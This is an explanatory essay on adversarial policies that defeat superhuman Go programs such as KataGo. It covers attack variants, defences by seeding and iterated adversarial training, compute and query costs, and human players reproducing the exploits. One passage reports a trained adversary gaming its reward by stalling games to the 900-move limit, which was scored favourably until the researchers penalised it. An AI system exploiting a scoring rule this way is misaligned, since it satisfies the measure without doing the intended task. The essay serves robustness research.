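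A second attack on the December network, which the team calls the gift attack, started from a version of the original adversary saved before it discovered rings. The team hoped this would expose a different weakness, and it did. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses. This mistake is hard to explain, because the network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, and giving away the stones would gain nothing even without the rule.

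The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply once KataGo searched more than about 1,000 visits. Some of the adversary's training compute went on an unrelated problem. It learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit, where training scored the unfinished board, and at one stage 59% of its games ended this way. It stopped only after the team scored such games as worse than an ordinary loss, by which time it had used about half of its 1,697 GPU-days.

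In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third adversary, again starting from the May 2023 adversary. They call it the big adversary because it builds a larger, oblong ring. After 293 GPU-days of training, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save compute.

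The big adversary needed about a quarter of the continuous adversary's extra training, even though its victim had more practice against rings. It also beats the December network more often at 65,536 visits (35% against 27%), so the December network wasn't the harder target. The team guesses that the continuous adversary's long series of opponents slowed it down and it happened to settle on a type of ring that was hard to improve. A difference of a few percentage points between two ratios can therefore reflect how the attackers trained as much as how robust the victims are.

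### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding depends on people to find and write down positions. The second defence automates this by training a victim and an adversary in turn, starting with the standard KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trains first, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest self-play. Once its win rate levels off, the victim is frozen and the adversary trains against it. The next round starts from the new pair.

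The table gives the compute for each round and the largest number of visits the victim used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Victim's most visits in adversary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
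| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. This ratio counts the first attack as 238 GPU-days, the team's estimate of what it would have taken with better settings. The attack actually took 703 GPU-days, and using that figure raises the ratio to about 20. The team also thinks it could have skipped a stage of the fourth round that used 420 GPU-days, which would lower the ratio to about 17.

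Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs can beat its opponent. The final victim, which I'll call the iterated defender, is also somewhat weaker at ordinary Go than the standard KataGo network, which wins 66% of their games when both use 4,096 visits.

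No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so it tests whether nine rounds of defence were enough. It won 59% of games against the iterated defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. Like all the earlier adversaries, it attacks rings of stones. The ring's shape and position change from round to round, but the changes make little difference to a human defender.

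The ninth adversary had an advantage that most attackers would lack, because its predecessors had trained against every intermediate version of the defender. To imitate an attacker without that access, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries using only the finished defender. The atari adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. The defender overlooks these captures until its own ring is lost. The stalling adversary started from the fully trained cyclic adversary and passes on its first few turns. At 512 visits, the atari adversary won 81% of games and the stalling adversary 91%, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%.

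### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu's explanation for the miscounted liberties depends on KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer combines the information at a point with that of its near neighbours. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs that lose to cyclic attacks, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and identifies convolutional networks as one feature they probably all share.

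A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets each patch draw on every other patch within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with such a network from scratch by self-play, without any seeded positions. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays just below the level of the best human on record, and at 65,536 visits slightly above it. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the third after misplaying a well-known opening sequence that early versions of KataGo also misplayed.

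The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuned adversary also beats a small convolutional network that the team trained the same way as the transformer, so the weakness it exploits isn't specific to transformers.

The transformer's errors persist on small boards, where a network needs less depth to connect distant points. In one 11-by-11 position containing a ring, the program, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, although Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 1.7%. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as the program became stronger.

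These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

### Total ratios

The table lists the attacks with their win rates and total ratios. The adversaries all searched the usual 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Games won by adversary | Total ratio |
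|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated defender | Ninth | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Iterated defender | Ninth | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
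| Iterated defender | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Iterated defender | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% ratio mostly reflects how little compute went into training the transformer, about a fortieth of what the standard KataGo network took, rather than how well the transformer resists attack. Dividing the adversary's 2,632 GPU-days by the standard KataGo's training compute instead would give 12%, in line with the other cyclic attacks. Most of those GPU-days went into training the original adversary, so the total ratio would have been about 395% even if the fine-tuning had used no compute.

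The 26% for the iterated defender needs a different correction because it counts 6,332 GPU-days on both sides. They were spent on the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, which the defence depended on, so they are included in the defender's 28,296 GPU-days as well as the ninth adversary's 7,337. Counting them only on the attacker's side raises the ratio to 33%.

KataGo's own training compute kept growing too, from 21,681 GPU-days for the standard network to 41,511 for the May 2024 one, and almost all the increase was ordinary self-play. An attack that costs the same number of GPU-days against both networks has about half the ratio against the later one. (The 41,511 may be slightly too high. The formula and data count that Tseng and colleagues give for this network produce about 38,300, which would raise the big adversary's ratio from 8.8% to 9.6%.)

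### Added ratios and the 8% figure

For attackers who can obtain an earlier adversary, the added ratio is the relevant one.

| Adversary | Starting point | Added GPU-days | Victim's GPU-days | Added ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 1,155 | 25,888 | 4.5% |
| Gift | Early version of the original | 1,697 | 33,482 | 5.1% |
| Continuous | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 33,482 | 3.3% |
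| Big | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 41,511 | 0.7% |
| Ninth | Eighth adversary | 1,005 | 28,296 | 3.6% |
| Atari | Early version of the original | 1,237 | 28,296 | 4.4% |
| Stalling | Original cyclic adversary | 211 | 28,296 | 0.7% |
| Transformer's | Original cyclic adversary | 409 | 563 | 73% |

The big adversary's ratio is 9% using total compute but 0.7% using only added compute. The ratios for the gift and atari adversaries change little because their starting point had used only 164 GPU-days. Sometimes an adversary needs no added compute. Without any training against the December 2023 network, the ninth adversary won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. This doesn't work for every pair, since the continuous adversary won only 5% of its games against the iterated defender.

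Tseng and colleagues also state that attackers can beat the seeded KataGo with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They don't show the calculation, but comparing the compute each side used after the original attack gives about the same figure. Training the May 2023 adversary, and then the big adversary from it, took 1,448 GPU-days beyond the original adversary's training. KataGo's training took 18,412 GPU-days between the last network before seeding and the May 2024 network, which makes the ratio 7.9%.

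Most of those 18,412 GPU-days would have gone into KataGo's training anyway, because more than 99% of the games were ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of the games started from seeded positions and took the usual amount of compute, the defence used about 55 GPU-days. By that estimate, the attack used 26 times as much compute as the defence. The 8% figure is useful for comparing an attacker's compute with the whole project's over the same period, but it greatly overstates the compute used for the defence.

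### What the defences gained

Defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. The defence in the fourth round of the iterated scheme took 8 GPU-days, and the attack in that round took 1,195. In KataGo's main run, a small number of extra positions stopped both the gift and continuous adversaries within three months.

The defences also made it harder to achieve a high win rate against heavy search. The original adversary reached 94% against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. No adversary in the table won more than 75% against a defended KataGo at that setting, although most had used more compute in total. There is therefore no demonstrated upper bound of 10% or less for these victims at 4,096 visits. Such bounds exist only at 512 visits, with 6% for the December 2023 network and 9% for the iterated defender.

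The comparison is more direct at a 50% win rate. The original adversary was winning most of its games against the standard KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, or 3.5% of KataGo's compute. The successful attack on the May 2024 network that used the least compute took 3,671 GPU-days, about five times as many, and its ratio of adversary to victim compute was about two and a half times as high. Attacking the iterated defender took about ten times as many GPU-days as the original attack. Each of these figures is an upper bound, so the true increase might be smaller, especially as the later adversaries' totals include all the compute from earlier training that may have been unnecessary.

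Search protects the defended programs against some adversaries better than others. The gift, atari and stalling adversaries nearly stop winning once the victim has a few thousand visits. Even with no search of their own, these three win 13% to 29% of games against a victim with 512 visits, so their wins at lower settings don't come only from searching more than the victim. The big and ninth adversaries still win when the victim has 65,536 visits. A defended victim needs more extra search to recover against its strongest adversaries than it would need to beat a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits.

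The failures at high visits don't prove that an attack is infeasible. The atari adversary's progress slowed towards the end of its training, but the original adversary also stalled before it learned to beat deep search. At least one strategy, the ninth adversary's, works against the iterated defender at 65,536 visits, and the outsiders' adversaries didn't learn it.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

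Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage over defenders. Their method found a successful attack on every program they tried, usually with a fraction of the victim's compute, and an expert on the team could carry out several of the attacks by hand. A defender has to remove every weakness because an attacker needs only one, and nine rounds of training didn't remove even the weakness to rings.

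Finding attacks takes 18 times as much compute as training against them, which can favor either the defender or the attacker, depending on who does the search. If outsiders find and publish the attacks, the defender only has to train against them and can respond quickly, as KataGo's developers did. A defender that wants a program to be safe before release must also do the search, which used 95% of the compute in the iterated scheme. Attackers can also build on earlier attacks. The big adversary took only 293 GPU-days to train, largely because it built on 3,378 GPU-days of training from its predecessors.

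I think the paper is right about a program that stays fixed after its release, which is the situation the compute ratio measures. Its argument is weaker for a program whose developers keep updating it, because an exploit may stop working soon after anyone notices it. The evidence is also unclear on whether attacks would keep needing more compute with further rounds. In the first round, 238 GPU-days were enough for the adversary to advance to a victim with 1,024 visits, while in the fifth round 862 GPU-days got it only to a victim with 32. But the ninth adversary beats all the earlier victims even at 4,096 visits, so the team thinks the middle rounds went badly because those adversaries got stuck on poor strategies.

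The team suggests reducing the compute needed to find attacks, so that defenders can train against many more of them. It also suggests training with a population of different players, and using defences that update the victim while an attacker is still learning. With defences of this last kind, the attacker would no longer face a frozen victim.

### Networks since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a ten-block version of ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, with a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring.

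The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the 720 games and ResTNet lost 23.91%. ResTNet was also much better at predicting which player would own the stones in a ring. Since the two networks had the same training data, the difference probably comes from the transformer layers. The convolutional network misjudged rings even though it had learned entirely from human games, so self-play, the suspected cause of this weakness, can't be the only one.

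Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against ResTNet, so their experiment doesn't give a compute ratio. All the other defences also lowered the loss rate against the original adversary before new adversaries beat them. ResTNet still lost almost a quarter of its games to an adversary that had never trained against it, far worse than the seeded KataGo's record. But the openings made these games harder for ResTNet than normal ones, because the adversary didn't have to build the ring first.

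KataGo has since adopted transformers too. According to the update log of its public training run, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to them on 25 August. The developers describe them there as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models, but added on 15 September that training problems were probably still holding them back. The strongest reliably rated network in the run is now a transformer.

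Judging by its name, that network has trained on about 6.5 billion rows of data, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If each row still takes as much compute as it did in 2023, the formula that Tseng and colleagues used gives roughly 66,000 GPU-days of training. An attack that used as much compute in total as the big adversary, 3,671 GPU-days, would then have a ratio of about 5.6%, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to defeat the network.

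The new networks differ from the transformer that lost to the cyclic attack because KataGo's main run had used seeded positions for years before it switched to transformers. The developers were still correcting blind spots in 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page of specially trained models. The update log lists no tests of the new transformers against a cyclic adversary. Their high ratings don't measure resistance to the attack, since KataGo calculates them from games between its own networks.

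## How many victim queries each attack used

KataGo's weights are public, so the attackers in the Go studies could query it on their own machines as often as they liked. An attacker who can reach a program only through its owner's server may be limited more by the number of queries than by compute. That number depends on whether a query means a game, a move by the victim or an evaluation by the victim's network.

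In a Go game where KataGo makes 135 moves and searches 4,096 visits for each, the attacker sees 135 actions, but KataGo's network runs about 590,000 times. Each pair of moves takes 4,096 evaluations in KataGo's own search and about 300 in the adversary's search. Only the adversary's 300 evaluations require gray-box access. The other 4,096 happen wherever KataGo is running, and an outside opponent sees only the chosen move.

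In the robot attacks by Gleave and colleagues, each agent acts once per timestep, so training one adversary for 20 million timesteps took about 20 million victim actions. The attackers had only black-box access, so they made no further evaluations of the victim. Training all five seeds took 100 million actions, and the hyperparameter search may have taken up to 2 billion more.

### Estimating the cyclic attack's queries

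Wang and colleagues report that the cyclic adversary trained on 1.01 million games but don't give the total number of moves, which can be estimated from their training settings. The adversary trained for 545 million steps and used each recorded position up to four times, which implies about 136 million positions (545 million / 4). Each position is one of the adversary's turns, and the players alternate, so the victim also made about 136 million moves, or about 135 per game.

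Estimating from game length gives a similar total. The win that Pelrine analysed in detail lasted 298 moves on a full-sized board of 361 points. The training games used boards of many sizes, averaging 265 points. If length is proportional to the number of points, the average game had about 220 moves. The victim made half of those, for a total of 111 million across all the training games.

About half of the adversary's 600 visits per move use the victim's network. Its search therefore made roughly

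136 million × 300 ≈ 41 billion

evaluations of that network, all of which needed gray-box access.

The victim's search is harder to estimate because its visits per move rose from 1 to 131,072 during training, but the compute records allow a rough estimate. The victims played without search for the first 227 million steps, so that stage had about 57 million victim moves and 17 billion evaluations. It took 164 GPU-days, or about 104 million evaluations per GPU-day. At the same rate, the remaining 2,059 GPU-days would have produced 214 billion evaluations, for a total of about 230 billion. But six of the first eleven victims had smaller networks that take less arithmetic, so the rate is probably too high for the later stage. Halving it for that stage gives a total of about 125 billion.

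Both totals assume that every visit runs the network. Reusing stored evaluations saves KataGo 20% to 50% of that work, so the real total is probably between 60 and 185 billion evaluations. This is roughly 100 billion, give or take a factor of two, or about 100,000 per game.

### Totals for each attack

The same method works for the later Go adversaries, because Tseng and colleagues list the training steps for each one and say that a million steps use about 250,000 positions. In the table, the robot actions and the numbers of games come from the studies, and the other Go numbers are estimates. The last column covers only the adversary's search, before any reduction from stored evaluations. Rows for fine-tuned adversaries leave out earlier training.

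| Attack | Games | Victim moves or actions | Evaluations in the adversary's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, original attack, one run | not reported | 20 million | none |
| Robots, attack with an imitator | not reported | 35 million | none |
| Pass | 91,800 | up to 12 million | up to 4 billion |
| Cyclic | 1.01 million | 136 million | 41 billion |
| May 2023 | not reported | 42 million | 13 billion |
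| Gift | not reported | 163 million | 49 billion |
| Continuous | not reported | 158 million | 47 billion |
| Big | not reported | 53 million | 16 billion |
| Nine rounds against the iterated defender | not reported | 900 million | 270 billion |
| Atari | not reported | 141 million | 42 billion |
| Stalling | not reported | 24 million | 7 billion |
| Transformer's | not reported | 82 million | 25 billion |

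The pass attack's numbers are upper limits because they are based on games as long as the cyclic adversary's, but the pass adversary wins by ending games early. The May 2023 figure is probably too high as well, because a crash caused that adversary to train repeatedly on old positions.

This section omits two attacks covered earlier because their training lengths can't be converted to victim actions without knowing how much play went into each iteration or step. Guo and colleagues' StarCraft adversary trained for 1.05 million iterations, and the exploiter of the AlphaZero replica trained for 100,000 learning steps.

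The pass attack used the fewest victim moves of the Go attacks, but it fails once the victim searches 32 visits per move. The stalling adversary used the next fewest, 24 million, but it started from a fully trained cyclic adversary. Its win rate collapses when the victim searches 4,096 visits. The big adversary used about twice as many moves as the stalling adversary and still wins most of its games at 65,536 visits.

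### A million games on a public server

Suppose KataGo's weights were secret and an attacker could play it only through a bot on a public server. At 20 minutes per game, the cyclic attack's 1.01 million games would take 38 years if played one at a time, 3.8 years with ten in parallel, or about 140 days with a hundred in parallel. The pass attack's 91,800 games would take three and a half years one at a time, or about four months with ten in parallel.

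Twenty minutes per game is realistic. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary played just over 2,300 games in a month on the KGS server, or one every 19 minutes. At that pace, a million games would take 37 years.

An attack through a server would probably need more games than these. The server's bot would play at one strength, whereas the cyclic adversary trained against 27 easier settings before it faced its hardest opponent. An adversary that starts from random weights would lose almost every game against a full-strength bot and learn very slowly. The server also wouldn't evaluate positions on request, so the adversary's search couldn't use the 41 billion evaluations it relied on here. An operator might well notice an account that plays thousands of nearly identical games.

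Starting from an existing adversary reduces the number of victim queries, but still leaves too many to be practical. The stalling adversary used 24 million victim moves, which at 135 per game is about 180,000 games, or nearly seven years of play one game at a time.

### Attacks with no training queries

An attacker can instead train against a program that anyone can download, then use the finished adversary on a different target. Wang and colleagues tried this with the cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which searched up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both programs are probably superhuman at those settings. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program, at 512 visits, lost 2.5% of its games to the same adversary.

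With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo, so the difference between them may be due to chance. But the wins are significant, since a player of novice strength should almost never beat programs like these. An attacker who wants only one win would need an average of about 16 games against Leela Zero, 28 against ELF OpenGo or 40 against the transformer.

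These rates are far below the 97% against KataGo, although all three programs misjudge rings. A human expert later beat Leela Zero with the cyclic attack, and a fine-tuned adversary beat the transformer. The difficulty is getting the target into the trap. In the game that Pelrine analysed, the adversary spent moves 74 to 189 surrounding KataGo's ring, which gave KataGo about 57 chances to save it. If KataGo had a 0.05% chance of playing a saving move on each turn, the trap would survive 97% of the time, but against a program with a 5% chance it would survive only 5% of the time. That program could save its ring without detecting the danger, simply by choosing a different move among several it rates about equally.

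One example is an early version of KataGo, which tends to make simple defensive captures even when it is far ahead and could gain more elsewhere. As the cyclic adversary trained, it won less often against this version, even though it was learning to beat much stronger ones. The expert who reviewed the games thought that the early version didn't see the trap and that its captures often saved the group by chance.

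The adversary's search makes the problem worse because it still predicts replies with KataGo's network, so it repeatedly mispredicts another program's moves. Prediction errors lose it games even against KataGo. In four of ten losses the expert reviewed, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let it escape, in some cases because it predicted that KataGo would not defend.

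Training against one victim also makes an adversary more specialised. The pass adversary at one point won more than 90% of its games against both the final KataGo network and an older one, but by the end of training its win rate against the older one had fallen to about 22%. Fine-tuning the cyclic adversary against the May 2023 network cut its win rate against the original KataGo from 97% to 56%. The gift adversary won no games against the standard KataGo network, even when that network used only 4 visits. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions this adversary creates, so the weakness was present, but the adversary couldn't steer the games towards it.

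Attacks transfer much better between closely related networks. The continuous adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits without ever training against it, though its last training opponent was a slightly earlier version from the same month. The May 2023 adversary won 47% of its games against its own victim and 13% against a KataGo network with a different design that had learned from the same self-play games. An attacker who can download last month's version of a program may therefore need few or no queries to the current one, while a program from another developer is a much harder target.

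### Replacing the victim's network with an imitation

An attacker without gray-box access could train a network to imitate the victim and use it to predict the victim's replies during the search. The games the adversary already has to play against the victim would provide the training examples.

Bui and colleagues did something similar with simulated robots. Their method repeats three steps as the adversary trains:

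1. The imitator takes the victim's place and plays against the current adversary.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the imitator's behaviour from the victim's recorded behaviour.
3. The imitator changes its policy so that the discriminator has more trouble telling them apart.

Only the recordings require the real victim, and they come from the adversary's ordinary training games. The imitator therefore adds computation but no victim queries beyond the 35 million timesteps.

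One complication is that the adversary keeps changing, so the situations in the recordings change too. Bui and colleagues prove that this effect fades as the adversary settles. If its policy changes from π to π′, the victim's expected reward changes by at most

γ × H × √(2 ln 2) / (1 − γ) × √D

Here H is the victim's largest absolute expected reward in any state, D is the largest difference between π and π′ in any state, measured by KL divergence, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The guarantee is loose. With a typical γ of 0.99, the bound is about 117 × H × √D, so it is useful only once the adversary has almost stopped changing.

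Wang and colleagues propose a version for Go but leave it as future work. They would start from a copy of the victim's network and fine-tune it on the moves the victim plays against the adversary. The search would take no more compute than it does now, and the copy might predict the victim's moves better than the victim's policy head does, because it would learn from moves the victim chose after searching. But copying the network requires white-box access. A black-box attacker would have to train the imitator from random weights, which takes many more examples. Bui and colleagues used tens of millions of timesteps for robots, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need even more.

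Part of the reason is that an attacker learns much less from a move than from an evaluation. An evaluation gives the probability of every legal move, while a game shows only the move the victim chose in each position. If the victim plays a certain defence 5% of the time, an attacker would have to see the same position about 475 times to estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Most Go positions never come up twice, so the imitator has to generalise from similar ones.

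The cyclic attack's training games contained about 136 million victim moves, which might be enough to train a useful imitator. Collecting them would still take a million games, so replacing the gray-box evaluations wouldn't by itself make the attack practical through a server. The attacker would also have to train the adversary mostly against the imitator and return to the real victim only for occasional corrections. That would work only if the imitator had learned the victim's mistakes as well as its good moves. Records of the victim's ordinary games would be a poor source of those mistakes because large rings rarely appear in them.

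## Whether human players can learn the exploits

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that trained the cyclic adversary, learned to play the attack by studying records of its games. He then beat the strongest bot on the KGS server in 14 of 15 games, with no help from a computer during play. A person who copies a published attack needs no training compute, so games like these help to show what it takes to use an exploit once someone has found it. They are much weaker evidence of whether people could have found it unaided, or how many players could carry it out.

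### Pelrine's games

The KGS bot, JBXKata005, ran a custom version of KataGo and held the server's highest official rank, 9 dan. Its operator had no connection with the research team. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, explains the one loss. Pelrine captured the ring in all 15 games, but in the lost game gave away so much of the rest of the board that the bot still had enough points to win.

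Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's results |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | not reported | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | not reported | won every game |
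| KataGo | 100,000 | one published win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | one published win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | won 6 of 9 |

These samples are small, so Pelrine's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100% against JBXKata005, and from 30% to 93% against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The single wins at 100,000 visits show that a person can beat a program searching that heavily, but not how often.

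Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits came against a network that Wu had trained for a tournament. According to *Human games*, this network should be at least as strong as the one the cyclic adversary trained against, so Pelrine's version of the attack didn't depend on the quirks of the original victim.

### How a person plays the attack

A human player using the exploit follows the adversary's plan. The player lures the program into forming a ring around a small group, surrounds the ring, and makes its capture unavoidable before the program detects the danger. Throughout the game, the player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

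Wang and colleagues mark the key moments in four of Pelrine's wins. The table gives the move number for each.

| Opponent | Inner group in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

In the KataGo game, Pelrine arranged the stones so that by move 95 the program's best move was to fill the gap in its ring. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend the finished ring.

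Against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to finish the encirclement. Leela Zero could still have escaped by capturing one of the groups around its ring, but it didn't try in time. The nine-stone game was even riskier because the bot's extra stones surrounded the inner group from the start, and at move 141 Pelrine's encirclement had several holes. The bot could have made its stones safe inside the encirclement or captured some of the key stones around it.

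A human attacker who knows the plan still has to keep count of the liberties of several groups at once, estimate the score, and play for a hundred moves or more from a position that would lose against an alert opponent.

### Wins by other players

According to Wang and colleagues, people outside the team have carried out the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. One player on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

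The Chinese company Tencent hasn't released its Go program FineArt, so outsiders can't run its network on positions of their choice or train an adversary against a private copy. But a person can learn the attack from games against KataGo and then try it on FineArt in ordinary games.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many people succeeded, how strong they were or how many games they lost. The list is good evidence that all five programs share the weakness, but it can't show how often the attack works, because players who try it and fail have little reason to publish their games.

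The weakest player with a reported success ranked about 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade. The account is second-hand. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion that RobertJasiek started in February 2023, another member mentions that a 5-kyu player had described a successful attempt two months earlier. The member doesn't say how much search the program used or how many attempts preceded the win.

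### Repeating the attacks on hardened programs

By the time of that discussion, KataGo had been training on ring positions for two months. Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the newest network had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture. He thought it was probably still quite exploitable by someone who made the ring's loss inevitable much earlier, because the network needed more training to trace the danger back from the final position to earlier ones.

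In 2024, after studying the new adversaries' games, Pelrine himself tried three of their attacks on the December 2023 KataGo network and a cyclic attack on the transformer program. Tseng and colleagues describe one win for each.

| Attack | Victim | Visits per move in Pelrine's win | Earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | some at 1 visit, several more at 256 and 512 |
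| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | more than 20 |
| Big | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 2 |
| Cyclic | Transformer | 65,536 | not reported |

The attack on the transformer was the easiest of the four, although that program used the most search. Pelrine used an inner shape like those in the original adversary's wins and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to escape. Tseng and colleagues report no human wins against the May 2024 network or the iterated defender.

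The continuous attack was the hardest to get working. Pelrine could build the ring and the unusual shape inside it, but KataGo kept defending in time. In the game he won, his final threat was to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, and the same move took away one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, so KataGo played elsewhere and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead, but it played elsewhere again.

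*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, suggests that the trick worked because capturing the tail was a natural move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring. KataGo also makes the critical mistake with 4,096 visits. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so Pelrine had added his own idea to the attack.

For the big attack, Pelrine aimed for a large ring and many liberties on the stones around it. He also encouraged KataGo to make an eye, an enclosed empty point, inside the ring. The adversary's games showed that the eye wasn't necessary, but it had seemed to help in some earlier attacks. He won on the third attempt. *Positional adversarial training* concludes that the big attack is much easier for people to learn than the continuous one. That is probably right, but practice may explain part of the difference. The winning games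 date from May and July 2024, so Pelrine had already played more than 20 games trying to trap the same network when he came to the big attack.

### Why the gift attack is hard for people

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the superko rule then forbids it to recapture. Pelrine had little trouble provoking this mistake when KataGo played without search. He found it harder to stay close enough in score for the mistake to matter, and some attempts failed because he was still behind after receiving the gift.

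In the game he won, he prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift, and KataGo eventually brought two of his dead groups back to life. He turned down an earlier offer because KataGo had a threat nearby that would have let it get around the superko rule. After KataGo played the threat and he answered it, the board would have been different, so recapturing would no longer have repeated an earlier position.

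At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to how the search divides its visits across the board. For the attack to work, the gift has to get enough visits for KataGo to choose it, but too few to show what happens two or three moves later. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search predicts that the opponent will accept the gift, follows that line and finds the danger.

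An attacker has to balance the value of moves over the whole board, and must do so more precisely as the victim searches more. The trained adversary can still do this when the victim uses 512 visits, perhaps because it can run KataGo's network during its own search.

A cyclic attack works better the less the victim searches near the ring. A human attacker can deliberately make the danger harder to see by giving the surrounding groups extra liberties, which puts more moves between the victim's last chance to avoid capture and the capture itself.

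### How much study and skill it takes

None of these accounts records how long Pelrine studied, but the failed attempts give a rough idea of his playing time. If each of the 21 or more games behind the continuous attack took 20 minutes, the pace of the adversary's games on KGS, he played for at least seven hours. He also spent an unknown amount of time going through game records.

He needed very few victim queries. The winning game lasted 290 moves, about half of them KataGo's. If the failed games were as long, he saw roughly 3,000 of KataGo's moves, while the adversary's last training stage used about 158 million. For the big attack, the figures are about 400 and 53 million. At these numbers, attacking through a public server is practical for a person but not for a program that has to learn by victim-play.

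Pelrine learned the attack from games played by the continuous adversary and its predecessors, which had used 4,476 GPU-days of compute. The first attacker needs the compute to discover the exploit, but later attackers can learn it from the game records.

Human players who use the exploits also need to be good at Go. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking, which is about equivalent to an international master in chess. Pelrine is an amateur, as the title says, but so is the novice who beat the cyclic adversary.

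Pelrine calls the strategy "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult" to learn, and says an intermediate player could use it to beat the programs, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023). The usual reply is that most Go players still couldn't, because the strategy only works for someone whose ordinary skills are already good.

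The two views are compatible if a determined mid-level player can learn the attack but can't win with it reliably. The 5-kyu player's success fits this, but one second-hand report is weak support. Nobody appears to have measured how a group of players learns the attack. A useful experiment would be to teach it to players of several ranks, have them all play the same program at a fixed number of visits, and count the games each needed before winning regularly. The best evidence about reliability comes from one expert who helped discover the exploit.

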